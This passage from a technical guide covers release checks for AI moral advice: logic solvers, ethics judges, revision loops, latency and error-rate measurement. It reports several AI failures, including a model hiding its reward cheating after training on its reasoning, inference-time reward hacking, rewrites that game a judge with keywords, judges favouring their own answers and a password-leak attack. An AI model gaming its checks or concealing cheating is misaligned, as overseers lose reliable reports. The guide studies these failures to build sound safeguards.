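The frog explanation does not include the claim that crushing is physical harm. The solver fills this gap by scoring how similarly two terms appear in ordinary text and treating them as the same if the score is high enough. "Crush" scored 0.672 against "physical harm", "compression" scored 0.776, and "pushing force" scored 0.823, so the solver used "pushing force". The proof therefore depends on treating a pushing force as physical harm. If the rule covered people, the same reasoning would make it wrong to push a child on a swing.

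A second published proof, about someone who lifted their parents' credit cards, has a worse fault. The solver treated "their credit cards" as equivalent to "lifting credit card without permission", with a score of 0.81, and concluded that this was theft. The same step would also classify paying off the parents' credit cards as theft.

The thresholds are also loose. Two terms need a similarity of only 0.5 to match, and the solver multiplies the scores along a proof and accepts a product above 0.13. Three matches of 0.51 would pass, since 0.51³ is about 0.133. Similarity measures of this kind can also give high scores to opposites such as "permitted" and "forbidden", because they appear in similar sentences, and a check on duties has to tell those words apart.

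Agreement between the solver and the model, the other half of the definition, is also weak evidence. The model wrote both the guess and the facts that the solver used, so one misunderstanding could affect both. After three rounds, the system's F1 for naming the violated principle was 57.6 on the easy statements, compared with 85.1 for people, so some of the "valid" explanations must have led to the wrong principle.

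All 311 statements described acts that people had judged wrong, so the test couldn't measure how often the system would "prove" that an innocent act was wrong. A developer would need that rate to estimate false rejections.

### A stricter successor

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) replaces the word matching with Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs. Isabelle doesn't treat two terms as the same just because they look similar, so if an argument needs "crushing is physical harm", somebody has to state it. The system also tries to prove a plain falsehood from the premises. If it succeeds, the premises contradict each other, and a language model revises them.

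With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, the share of valid explanations rose from 41% to 95% for inferences about everyday scenes, and from 7% to 73% for science questions. Each set had only 100 items, and neither was about ethics. There seems to be no published test of this stricter method on moral arguments.

The lower figures matter more for a checker, which has to judge the argument given in the draft. The system reaches 95% by rewriting explanations until they pass, so that figure measures how often a model can eventually produce a provable argument.

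### Deriving a rule and applying it

Logic-Explainer's researchers wrote its moral rules in advance, but a checker for open-ended advice will often have only general values such as loyalty or care. It then has to judge both the reasoning that derives a rule for the situation from a value, as in "A loyal colleague wouldn't reveal a coworker's diagnosis without asking him," and the reasoning that applies the rule, as in "Telling the manager would reveal it, so you shouldn't."

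*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the rule as deductive reasoning. Deriving the rule is abductive, which means reasoning from a statement to something that would make it true. For example, we assume that the user is loyal and ask what behaviour would make that true. There can be several good answers, since loyalty might mean keeping the colleague's secret or getting him help against his wishes.

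Their test, AMAeval, covers both kinds. In one example, a doctor considers helping a terminally ill patient to die. The reasoning starts from the value of sanctity, derives the rule that he should uphold the sanctity of life, and concludes that helping the patient would break it. The team tested 18 open models, leaving out models trained to reason at length.

When the models judged someone else's reasoning, as a checker must, their best accuracy was 41.6% on how rules were derived and 70.7% on how they were applied. Part of this gap arises because the models chose from five ratings for a derivation but only two for an application, so random guessing would score about 20% and 50% respectively. Still, 70.7% on a two-way choice is poor for a release check.

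The models did better when they wrote the reasoning themselves. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 80.4% for deriving rules and 98.1% for applying them, and 17 of the 18 models did worse at deriving rules than at applying them. The comparison is fairer here because a trained classifier marked the answers, with only two possible verdicts for each task. But that classifier agreed with people only 75% of the time, so a score of 98.1% is hard to trust.

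A model may be fairly good at checking how a draft applies a rule but worse at judging how the draft derived it. If this difference is real, it is a particular problem for moral advice, because the rule introduces the moral premise. The model could approve a careful argument that starts from a poor understanding of loyalty.

### Contradictions between answers

A service can also give two users opposite advice, each with a good argument. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) looked for such contradictions in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They wrote four scenarios, including one about whether to lie to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in the language of duties, outcomes and character. The three models gave 108 answers in total.

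Gemini models and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permitted. For each group of three questions, the researchers then compared the answers that came from the same model and counted how many pairs conflicted.

The headline result, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from the dementia scenario with questions about duties, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across the whole study, the published rates work out to 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Llama accounted for 10 of the 19 contradictions, GPT-OSS for 5 and Mistral, the smallest model, for 4.

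Even 18% may be too high, because some of the conflicts aren't contradictions in the ordinary sense. In one dementia pair, the right choice depended on motivations and consequences in one of Llama's answers, and on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because one formula described a state of affairs and the other an obligation, although both answers could easily be true.

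Another conflict depends on how the researchers translated "morally correct". Asked how to divide a library budget, Llama called it "morally correct" to give more money to small branches. In another answer, it said that favouring busy branches could be justifiable. The researchers translated "morally correct" as an obligation, which rules out favouring the busy branches, so the two answers contradict each other. If the phrase only means "permitted", the answers are consistent because both choices can be permitted.

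The questions in a group also differed in more than wording. One dementia question was whether it is right to lie despite a duty to be truthful, and another was whether it is right to tell the truth despite a duty to protect her. So some change in emphasis between the answers is reasonable.

Larger models seem steadier when a moral question is reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral questions in two wordings each. Every model gave both wordings the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of the ten questions. Ten questions are too few for a precise rate, and the reasons can differ even when the verdicts match. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning modes, their verdicts changed in 1% to 9% of 100 scenarios, but the ethical theory they cited changed in 9% to 19%. A logic check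 examines the reasons, which were less stable than the verdicts in this test.

### Why a single answer is not enough

Suppose two users ask a model the same question about a colleague with epilepsy. The model tells one, "Employees must report anything that could endanger a colleague, and a seizure could, so you must tell the manager." It tells the other, "You must never reveal a colleague's illness, so you must not tell the manager." Both arguments are valid and neither answer contradicts itself, but the two answers contradict each other. A checker that examines one answer at a time can't find this contradiction, however good its logic is.

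Comparing every answer with every other would be impractical, because a service that produces 100,000 answers a day would have about 5 billion pairs to check. The service could instead record only the moral rules that its answers rely on, which would be fewer and needn't include anyone's private information. The checker would then compare each new rule with the recorded ones. The service would also need to record any conditions on a rule, because advice to tell the manager about a forklift driver who blacks out at the wheel doesn't contradict advice to keep an office worker's epilepsy private.

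A written standard lets the checker prevent some contradictions without comparing answers. If the standard requires confidentiality in a certain case, the checker can reject every answer that recommends disclosure in that case. If the standard permits either choice, "you must tell the manager" states a duty that the standard doesn't contain, so the checker can have the generator write "you may" instead.

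## Deciding on release and rewriting rejected drafts

The logical and ethical checks can return a dozen findings about one draft, but the user gets a single response. A developer needs a rule that turns the findings into one action: release the draft as is, release it with a caveat, rewrite it, ask the user a question, refuse, or refer the case to a person.

### From findings to an action

Under the rule in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the customer's software ranks the findings from the company's logic checker by severity and acts on the worst one.

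| Worst finding | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Valid | Release the answer. |
| Satisfiable | Rewrite it to include the missing conditions, or ask the user about them. |
| Invalid | Rewrite it. If several attempts fail, block it and send a standard message. |
| Impossible | Ask the user to clarify. |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Ask the user which meaning is right. |
| TooComplex | Split the text up, or say that the system couldn't verify it. |
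| NoTranslations | Release it without this check, or rely on other safeguards. |

AWS's sample code ranks "NoTranslations" as milder than "Valid", so if the checker proves one claim and can't express another in the policy's variables, the software releases both. That is reasonable when the unchecked claim is small talk about the weather. But the prediction that the colleague will have a seizure would probably also be labeled "NoTranslations", so a combined check has to treat "not checked" differently from "passed".

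A caveat such as "This assumes he doesn't operate machinery" suits advice that is right under a certain condition. Caveats do little to prevent harm, though. If the system added "This may not be appropriate in every workplace" to the epilepsy draft, the user would still read that they must report him.

Asking the user a question makes sense when one missing fact would change the verdict, such as whether the colleague drives a forklift truck. Referral to a person suits serious cases that competent people disagree about, if the user can wait and the conversation isn't too private to share. Refusal is for cases where the system can't find an acceptable answer, though a refusal can still be of some use. For example, *CareGuardAI* (2026), which checks medical answers for patients, replaces a blocked answer with a message such as advice to see a health professional.

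### A veto or a weighted score

With a veto, a draft needs to pass both checks. With a weighted score, the system combines a logic score L and an ethics score E, and releases the draft if the result reaches a threshold t:

w × L + (1 − w) × E ≥ t

Suppose both scores run from 0 to 10, the weights are equal (w = 0.5) and the threshold is 6. The scores below are invented but plausible.

| Draft | Logic | Ethics | Weighted score |
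|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who might fall ill at work should lose their job. He might fall ill at work. So he should lose his job. | 10 | 2 | 6.0 |
| He has epilepsy. So you should ask him privately how you can help. | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| He could have a seizure at work. You could ask him what he'd like people to do if that happens. | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

All three drafts pass, including the one that recommends dismissing a man for his illness. Its perfect logic score offsets its low ethics score. A draft with a logic score of 10 passes if its ethics score is at least (t − 10w) ÷ (1 − w), which is 2 here. Raising the threshold to 7.5 would raise that minimum to 5, but a draft that scored 6 for logic and 8 for ethics would then fail.

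*CareGuardAI* scores each answer for clinical risk and for the risk of invented content, and releases it only if both scores are 2 or lower.

When either check can veto a draft, false rejections add up. If each check wrongly stops 10% of good drafts, and their mistakes are independent, the two together stop 19%. A strict veto would also block the second draft in the table, which is kind and sensible but badly argued.

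A developer can soften the veto by giving the two checks different consequences. The system never releases a draft that fails on ethics, but it sends one that fails only on logic back for rewriting. If rewriting doesn't fix the draft, the system can cut the faulty inference and release the advice without it. This seems better than any choice of weights, because a logical fault in good advice usually does less damage than bad advice backed by a valid argument.

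### Order and delay

If the developer only needs a yes or no, the system can run the faster check first and skip the other when the draft fails. This saves less when the generator will rewrite the draft, because the rewrite may fix the reported fault and then fail the other check. Running both checks at once gives the generator both sets of comments and takes only as long as the slower check. With a 2-second ethical check and a 10-second logical check, the user waits 10 seconds instead of the 12 needed to run one after the other.

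Both checks need to run again after every rewrite, because a change that satisfies one can make the draft fail the other.

Users dislike waiting for a complete answer, so some guards check text while the model is still writing it. *SentGuard* (2026), which describes a guard that works sentence by sentence, gives formulas for the total time. N is the number of tokens in the answer, v the number the model writes per second, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check:

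- one check of the whole answer: N/v + D
- a pause for a check after every sentence: N/v + M × D
- a check of each sentence while the model writes the next: N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(Mv)) + D

The average answer in the paper has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and one check takes 36 milliseconds. The table applies the formulas to that guard and to a slow logic check that takes 10 seconds, assuming the model writes 50 tokens per second.

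| Method | Fast guard | Slow logic check |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole answer | 3.2 s | 13.2 s |
| A pause after every sentence | 3.8 s | 163.2 s |
| Checks during writing | 3.2 s | 160.2 s |

With the fast guard, checking during writing takes no longer overall, and the first sentence can appear after about a quarter of a second. With the slow check, the user would wait nearly three minutes.

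A check on a partial answer can also miss faults that come later. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that a monitor built for partial text detected about half of harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. A detector trained only on complete answers did clearly worse on partial ones. Both faults in the epilepsy draft, however, are in its last sentence.

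Rewriting makes it even harder to display an answer before the check is finished. If the answer fails the check halfway through, the system has to replace sentences that the user has already read, and replacing "you must report him" doesn't make the user forget it. If a service can tell in advance which answers will give advice about other people, it could hold back only those and display simple factual answers as the model writes them.

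### The revision loop

Rewriting a rejected draft and checking it again forms a revision loop. With a limit of three rewrites, it looks like this:

```
draft = generate(question)
rewrites = 0
repeat:
    faults = check_logic(question, draft) + check_ethics(question, draft)
    if there are no faults:             release draft, stop
    if only the user can fill the gap:  ask the user, stop
    if rewrites == 3:                   send fallback message, stop
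    draft = rewrite(question, draft, faults)
    rewrites = rewrites + 1
```

*CareGuardAI* also stops after three rewrites, and AWS recommends a limit of two to five. Here is how the epilepsy draft might go through the loop:

1. The logical check finds that "will" doesn't follow from "can" and that the duty to report has no support. The ethical check finds that the advice reveals a man's health condition without his agreement.
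2. The generator writes: "Your colleague could have a seizure at work. Employees must report anyone who could, so you must tell the manager." The logical check passes this. The ethical check rejects it and names the new rule about reporting as the problem.
3. The generator writes: "Your colleague could have a seizure at work. Ask him in private what he'd like people to do if that happens." Both checks pass, and the user gets this answer.

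At the third step, the generator could instead have written, "Epilepsy affects everyone differently, and every workplace has its own rules. You may want to seek advice." That draft contains almost no argument and no harmful recommendation, so it would pass both checks while telling the user nothing. The loop therefore also needs to test whether the draft answers the question. AWS suggests instructing the model to answer the question when it rewrites a draft, and to explain what information is missing if it can't, but nothing then tests whether the model has done so.

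Specific comments help the generator revise more than a bare rejection does. *RAIL Guard* (2026) describes a system that scores answers on eight dimensions and tells the rewriting model which ones failed and why. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a system that identifies the policies a draft most strongly appears to violate and passes them on in plain language. The same assessor then checks the rewrite, and a refusal replaces any draft that still fails at the rewrite limit. AWS also lets customers return the best draft with a warning at that point. That may be acceptable for a gap in the logic, but not for a draft that failed the ethical check.

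### Compliance by design

In *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2027; results released November 2026), Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues tested a revision loop with no limit. One model answers a question, a second judges the answer for fairness, and a third rewrites it until the judge approves.

The judge checks the answer against 15 guidelines, which the researchers drew from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. One forbids evaluating a person by sensitive attributes or personal traits, and another forbids recommending unfair restrictions on access to work, education or healthcare. The judge receives the answer and the guidelines but not the question, so it would miss a stereotype in the question that the answer merely confirms, as in "Yes, in most cases." For each violation, it returns the guideline, the offending words and a reason. The rewriting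 model receives all of this, along with the question and every earlier rejected version.

The researchers started with 360 questions about subjects such as age, disability and religion. A model reworded each question up to four times to make an unfair answer more likely, and the researchers kept the 262 questions that produced an unfair answer. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in every combination of the three roles. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken.

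| Generator | Judge | Rewriter | Violations found | Average rounds | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT | GPT | 621 | 2.20 | 9 |
| GPT | GPT | Claude | 613 | 2.10 | 40 |
| Claude | GPT | GPT | 1,763 | 4.03 | 144 |
| Claude | GPT | Claude | 675 | 2.15 | 7 |
| GPT | Claude | GPT | 398 | 1.76 | 5 |
| GPT | Claude | Claude | 368 | 1.70 | 3 |
| Claude | Claude | GPT | 445 | 1.74 | 10 |
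| Claude | Claude | Claude | 221 | 1.37 | 5 |

Parziale and colleagues say that the two single-family combinations had the lowest violation counts, but the all-GPT combination had the third highest. The choice of judge explains the pattern better, since every combination with GPT as the judge had a higher count than every combination with Claude as the judge. We can't tell from the counts which judge was right.

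The violation counts also don't measure how unfair the first drafts were. The combinations with 1,763 and 675 violations had the same generator and judge but different rewriters. Most of the extra violations must therefore have come from later rounds, in which the GPT rewriter kept producing text that the judge rejected.

In all eight combinations, every answer eventually complied. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the loop had no limit and stopped only when the judge approved, so it could only reach 100% or run forever. The same judge drove the rewriting and certified the result, and the researchers report no review of the final answers by people or by a different judge.

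A long loop also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge has a 3% chance of wrongly approving a certain kind of bad answer each time it checks one, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval is about 11% over 4 such checks and 99% over 144. Parziale and colleagues let the loop run to see how much rewriting each combination needed, but they say a system in real use should have a limit.

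### Fourteen questions without an answer

In their experiments on Amazon's logic checker, Bayless and colleagues compared loops driven by different checkers, using the 522 question-answer pairs from their main test. In each loop, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answer using the checker's comments, and the same checker examined it again, for up to ten rounds. The rewriting instructions were the same for every checker. The last column covers 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source document.

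| Checker | Approved at the start | After one round | After ten rounds | Unanswerable questions with an approved answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 of 14 |
| Three judges who must agree | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 of 14 |
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 of 14 |

The single judge approved nearly every answer after one round of rewriting. Either the rewriting fixed almost all the problems, or it made the answers acceptable to the judge without fixing them.

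Bayless and colleagues also had the checkers score one another's final answers, but when two checkers disagree, their verdicts alone don't show which is wrong. The formal checker approved only about a tenth of the answers from the single judge's loop, but it also rejects most correct answers. The published figures imply that the three judges rejected about 53 of the 123 answers that the formal checker had approved.

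The 14 unanswerable questions are firmer evidence because people, not a model, labelled them by reading the documents, before any of these checkers existed. Rewriting a draft doesn't change whether the document contains the answer, yet the single judge eventually approved an answer to all 14.

Bayless and colleagues count every approved answer to an unanswerable question as an error, although a rewrite that admitted "the document doesn't say" would deserve to pass. The sample is also small, with only 14 such answers. A checker that approved 23.6% of answers at random would approve no more than one of the 14 about 12% of the time, so the formal checker's good result may be largely due to its rejecting most answers. The three judges approved 64% of the answers to unanswerable questions and 78% of answers overall, so by the end of the loop a judge's approval was only weak evidence that the question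 had an answer.

Rewriting helped in another experiment, which used the policies of six businesses, such as refund and insurance rules. Three rounds of comments from the formal checker raised the share of approved answers from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the improvement came from answers that were right only under conditions they hadn't stated. The checker supplied a scenario in which the answer would be false, and the model corrected the answer by adding the missing condition.

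Rewriting did little for answers that the checker couldn't translate or translated in conflicting ways. The fault in those cases was usually in the formal version of the policy, such as a missing variable. A loop that can change only the answer will keep rewriting it without correcting that fault.

### Firmer verdicts, no better judgement

A judge that agrees well with people can still be a bad target to optimize for. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, studied this in training rather than at release. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a solver to confirm that the two duties in each, as translated into logic, couldn't both be met. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 wrote arguments about a dilemma, eight at a time. The same model compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it preferred.

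The researchers first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, and by the usual standards it did respectably. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it chose the same argument both times. When it had a preference, it chose the argument people had rated higher 78.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a much larger version of Gemma 4. Both models did little better than chance when people's ratings were close (55.0% and 57.1%), but they agreed with people 93.3% and 95.0% of the time when people had a strong preference.

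| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

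After training, the model was more decisive and consistent. But it flattered users as much as before, accepted their framing more often, and got slightly worse at finding the moral of a fable, the only one of these tests with an agreed right answer. Its style changed the most. The judge favoured words such as "must" and "should" above every other feature the researchers measured, and the trained model used them far more.

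That result is a problem for the epilepsy draft, whose main faults are the words "will" and "must", which the facts don't support. Repeatedly revising drafts towards what this judge prefers could turn "you could ask him" into "you must report him".

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once for each set-up, and no person rated its new arguments. Their figures also don't carry over directly to a revision loop, because training changes a model permanently while a loop changes only one answer. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a related effect in a small run where training also acted on the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with cheating for reward became 61% less frequent, while the share of such cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

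The same pressure can operate without training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the best score. If the score measures quality imperfectly, stricter selection tends to improve the answers at first and then make them worse. The paper proves that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment closer to a revision loop, in which one model repeatedly judged another's output. The judge's scores kept rising while the quality of the output fell.

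*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised a model's instructions to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the program made the model open every explanation with a standard passage full of them. This raised the scores but added nothing to the explanations. The judge had agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases the developers used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

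### When repeated checking works

A second attempt can still be useful. Watts and Sokol make a mathematical case for repeated checking in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their system, n copies of a checker vote on a draft, and the system releases it if at least k approve. Otherwise the generator starts from scratch, without seeing any comments.

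Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let p_bad and p_good be the chances that a bad and a good draft win enough votes. The share of released drafts that are bad is then

failure rate = b × p_bad ÷ (b × p_bad + (1 − b) × p_good)

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem and a user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in 62% of the time, so b = 0.62. A single checker approved 20.6% of bad answers and 72.9% of good ones. With six checkers and a threshold of three, a bad answer gets through 10.7% of the time and a good one 95.1%. The formula gives a failure rate of 15.5%. (The paper says that four of the six had to approve, but its predictions fit a threshold of three.)

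When Watts and Sokol ran the system until it had released 1,000 answers, 15.6% were wrong, almost exactly as predicted. Each released answer cost about 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one. In a second test, a customer-service bot had to protect a password. It gave the password away in 22% of its replies to one attack without checks, and in 3.2% of released replies with them.

These are better grounds for trusting a loop than a rising approval rate because they don't depend on the checker's judgement. The maths problem has a known answer, and a leaked password is easy to recognise.

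Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as spending on checks rises. They estimate from a sample of drafts that reducing the failure rate to one in a trillion would cost between 109 and 160 times as much as an unchecked answer. The proof requires the draft that the checkers are most likely to approve to be safe. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible drafts is enormous.

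If the condition fails, adding checks increases the share of released drafts that are bad. Suppose 1% of drafts have a flaw that makes checkers more likely to approve them, so that each checker approves these drafts 99% of the time and good drafts 95% of the time. A system that required 100 approvals out of 100 would release 37% of the bad drafts but only 0.6% of the good ones. About 38% of released drafts would then be bad, compared with 1% without any checks. The developer might not foresee the problem, because a sample of 100 drafts would contain no bad ones 37% of the time.

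A likely example of such a draft is the epilepsy answer that predicts a seizure as a certainty but ends with kind advice. Judges tend to overlook bad reasoning when they like the conclusion, and copies of the same judge will tend to overlook the same errors.

The calculation also assumes that each new draft is independent of the last. A revision loop breaks that assumption, because the generator writes each new draft in response to the checker's comments on the previous one. This makes real repairs more likely, as with the missing conditions in the business policies, but it also makes the generator more likely to produce flaws that the checker misses. Starting afresh avoids the second problem but discards useful comments.

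A developer could combine the two by allowing two or three rewrites with comments, then passing the result to a different judge whose comments the generator never sees. The second judge may share some of the first one's blind spots, so the developer should also test the whole loop on questions that have no acceptable answer, such as ones the policy doesn't cover. If the loop releases anything other than an admission that it can't answer, it has made a mistake that its approval rate would count as a success.

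## How often the check is wrong

To find out how often a checker is wrong, a developer has to compare its decisions with people's independent judgements of the same drafts. The developer can't work this out from the checker's approval rate.

### Testing the whole stage

The drafts should be a random sample from real use. The developer has to save them before the check, because a log of released answers leaves out the drafts that were wrongly rejected. The people who label the drafts should see the user's question, but not the result of the check.

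Separate groups should label each draft's logic and ethics. Someone who has just decided that the epilepsy draft gives bad advice may judge its reasoning more harshly, and people, like models, tend to accept a poor argument when they like its conclusion. One group can mark every inference that the draft doesn't support well enough, while the other decides whether the advice is acceptable. Several people should label each draft so the developer can measure how often they disagree.

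If the checker rejects the epilepsy draft as "unlicensed medical advice", the rejection counts as correct in a simple tally, even if the labellers found a different fault. The test should therefore record whether the checker named a fault that the labellers also found. If the system rewrites rejected drafts, people should label the final answers too.

Sometimes a program can't read the judge's verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had to drop 55 of 300 cases for one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, for this reason. A developer can't drop such cases from a live service. If the system releases drafts whose verdicts are unreadable, every bad draft among them becomes a false approval.

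### Why most stopped drafts may be good

A hypothetical service produces 100,000 drafts, of which 1% are unacceptable. Its checker catches 90% of the bad drafts and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones.

| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable drafts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable drafts | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

Only 900 of the 2,880 drafts the checker stopped, or 31%, should have been stopped. The checker is right about 97.9% of all drafts, but releasing every draft would be right 99% of the time. The soundness measure from Amazon's tests, which counts false approvals as a share of all cases, would score this checker at 99.9%.

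The share of stopped drafts that deserved it depends heavily on how common bad drafts are, even if the checker's error rates stay the same:

| Share of drafts that are bad | Bad drafts stopped | Good drafts stopped | Share of stopped drafts that were bad | Bad drafts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 10 |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 100 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 1,900 | 70% | 500 |
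| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 1,000 |

Unsupported inferences are probably much more common in chatbot answers than unethical advice. If 10% of drafts had a logical fault and 1% had an ethical one, a logic check and an ethics check with the same error rates could give very different results, with most of the logical complaints justified and most of the ethical ones false alarms.

Rare faults also make the catch rate hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 drafts from this service would contain about 10 bad ones. If the checker caught nine of them, the measured rate would be 90%, with a 95% uncertainty range of 60% to 98%. Catching 90 out of 100 would narrow the range to between 83% and 94%, but finding 100 bad drafts by random sampling would require labelling about 10,000 drafts. The false-rejection rate is much easier to measure precisely. If the checker stopped 20 of the 990 good drafts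 in the smaller sample, the range would be 1.3% to 3.1%. These ranges use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

The developer could save work by sampling stopped and released drafts separately. A few hundred stopped drafts are enough to estimate how many were rightly stopped. Released drafts are harder to assess, because only about one in 970 is bad, and a sample of 1,000 has a 36% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contained none, there could still be about 290 bad drafts among all those released, and the checker would then have caught only 76% of the bad drafts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) cites a theoretical result that limits how well any finite test can certify a system whose errors are rare, so the difficulty doesn't come only from how the drafts are sampled.

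All these rates describe ordinary use. Determined users can get harmful text past such checks, and theoretical results limit what any filter can guarantee.

### Vague drafts and disputed labels

When the checker and the labellers disagree, the checker isn't always at fault.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the checker | Every labeller rejects "he will have a seizure", but the checker approves it. | Improve the checker. |
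| A vague draft | The checker takes "report him" to mean now, and the labellers take it to mean after a seizure. | Have the generator say which it means. |
| A disputed label | Labellers split over whether the user may break a promise to protect the colleague. | Settle the point in the policy, or report such cases separately. |

Simple labelling mistakes distort the test results most when bad drafts are rare. Suppose the labellers find all 1,000 bad drafts in the hypothetical service, but also mark 1% of the good ones as bad. That adds 990 good drafts to the list of bad ones. The checker rightly releases nearly all of them, and the test counts each release as a false approval. The checker's measured catch rate falls from 90% to 46%, although the checker hasn't changed. A second look at every draft marked as bad would remove most of these mistakes, and would take little work because there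 are so few of these drafts.

A second look won't resolve real disagreement between labellers, and a majority label hides it. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) therefore compares judges with the whole spread of human answers instead of a single correct label. A simpler method, used in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), is to report results separately for cases where the labellers were unanimous and cases where they split. Errors on the unanimous cases are much better evidence of a faulty checker than errors on the split ones.

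Instructions can also be vague. On most of the rating scales that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, model judges gave lower marks than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the people were following conventions that the judges' criteria didn't mention, such as what counts as a top mark. If that is right, a clearer rule might solve the problem, but a better model wouldn't.

### A test of 37 judges

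In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) compared model judges' verdicts with human labels on 534 items in eight sets. In six sets, the judges had to decide whether a text contained something undesirable, such as encouragement to harm, personal information or material that could damage a brand. In the seventh, they had to decide whether two statements meant the same thing, and in the eighth, whether an answer was true according to a reference.

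The researchers began with 37 general models and five styles of instruction, and dropped the weaker ones in stages. They first removed seven models that couldn't reliably return a verdict in the required format. After tests on part of the material, 12 models and three styles remained. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were among the models dropped, because content filters blocked the test items. A developer should check for this early, since a checker can't judge harmful drafts if its filters block them.

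On the full sets, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning was the best judge, with an F1 of 0.96. Every remaining combination of model and instructions was at least 95.5% consistent over five identical runs. Biskupski and Kleber also read some of the explanations and rated up to 98% of GPT-4o's as high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of Qwen2.5 7B's. Qwen's explanations sometimes didn't match its verdicts.

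Asking a model to review its own verdict made nearly every combination worse. Two of the smaller models declined most, while GPT-4o's F1 fell by 0.01. Specialised guard models did worse on average than the general Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because they couldn't adapt to custom criteria such as harm to a brand.

The F1 of 0.96 would not carry over to a live service, because the sets contained similar numbers of good and bad items. A judge that was wrong about 4% of each would score 0.96 on such a set. In the hypothetical service, the same judge would catch 960 of the 1,000 bad drafts but also stop 3,960 good ones. Only about 20% of its rejections would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.32.

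A single person labelled all the items, so the study can't show how often people would have disagreed. The few GPT-4o explanations that fell short did so because the model had interpreted the task differently from that person, which may be a fault in the instructions. All the texts were in English, and none of the eight sets tested whether a conclusion followed from its reasons. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher, but their scores on balanced sets would fall in the same way.

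### Judges that favour their own answers

Models tend to rank their own answers higher than other models do, which matters because many developers will be tempted to use one model to both write and check answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models favoured their own answers, even those whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced the effect only slightly.

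A model can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. If it has learned a mistaken view about a treatment, it will recommend that treatment and rank highly any answer that does the same, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested a related explanation, that judges are simply unreliable on questions they got wrong themselves. They repeated four earlier studies of self-preference and added a control in which the judge assessed another model's wrong answer instead of its own. With this control, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

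Why a model approves its own mistakes matters less for a release check than it does to researchers. A model that has mistakenly learned that employees must report anyone with epilepsy may both write that advice and approve it, whether or not it recognises the text as its own. Tests of the check should therefore pair the same generator and checker as the live service does.

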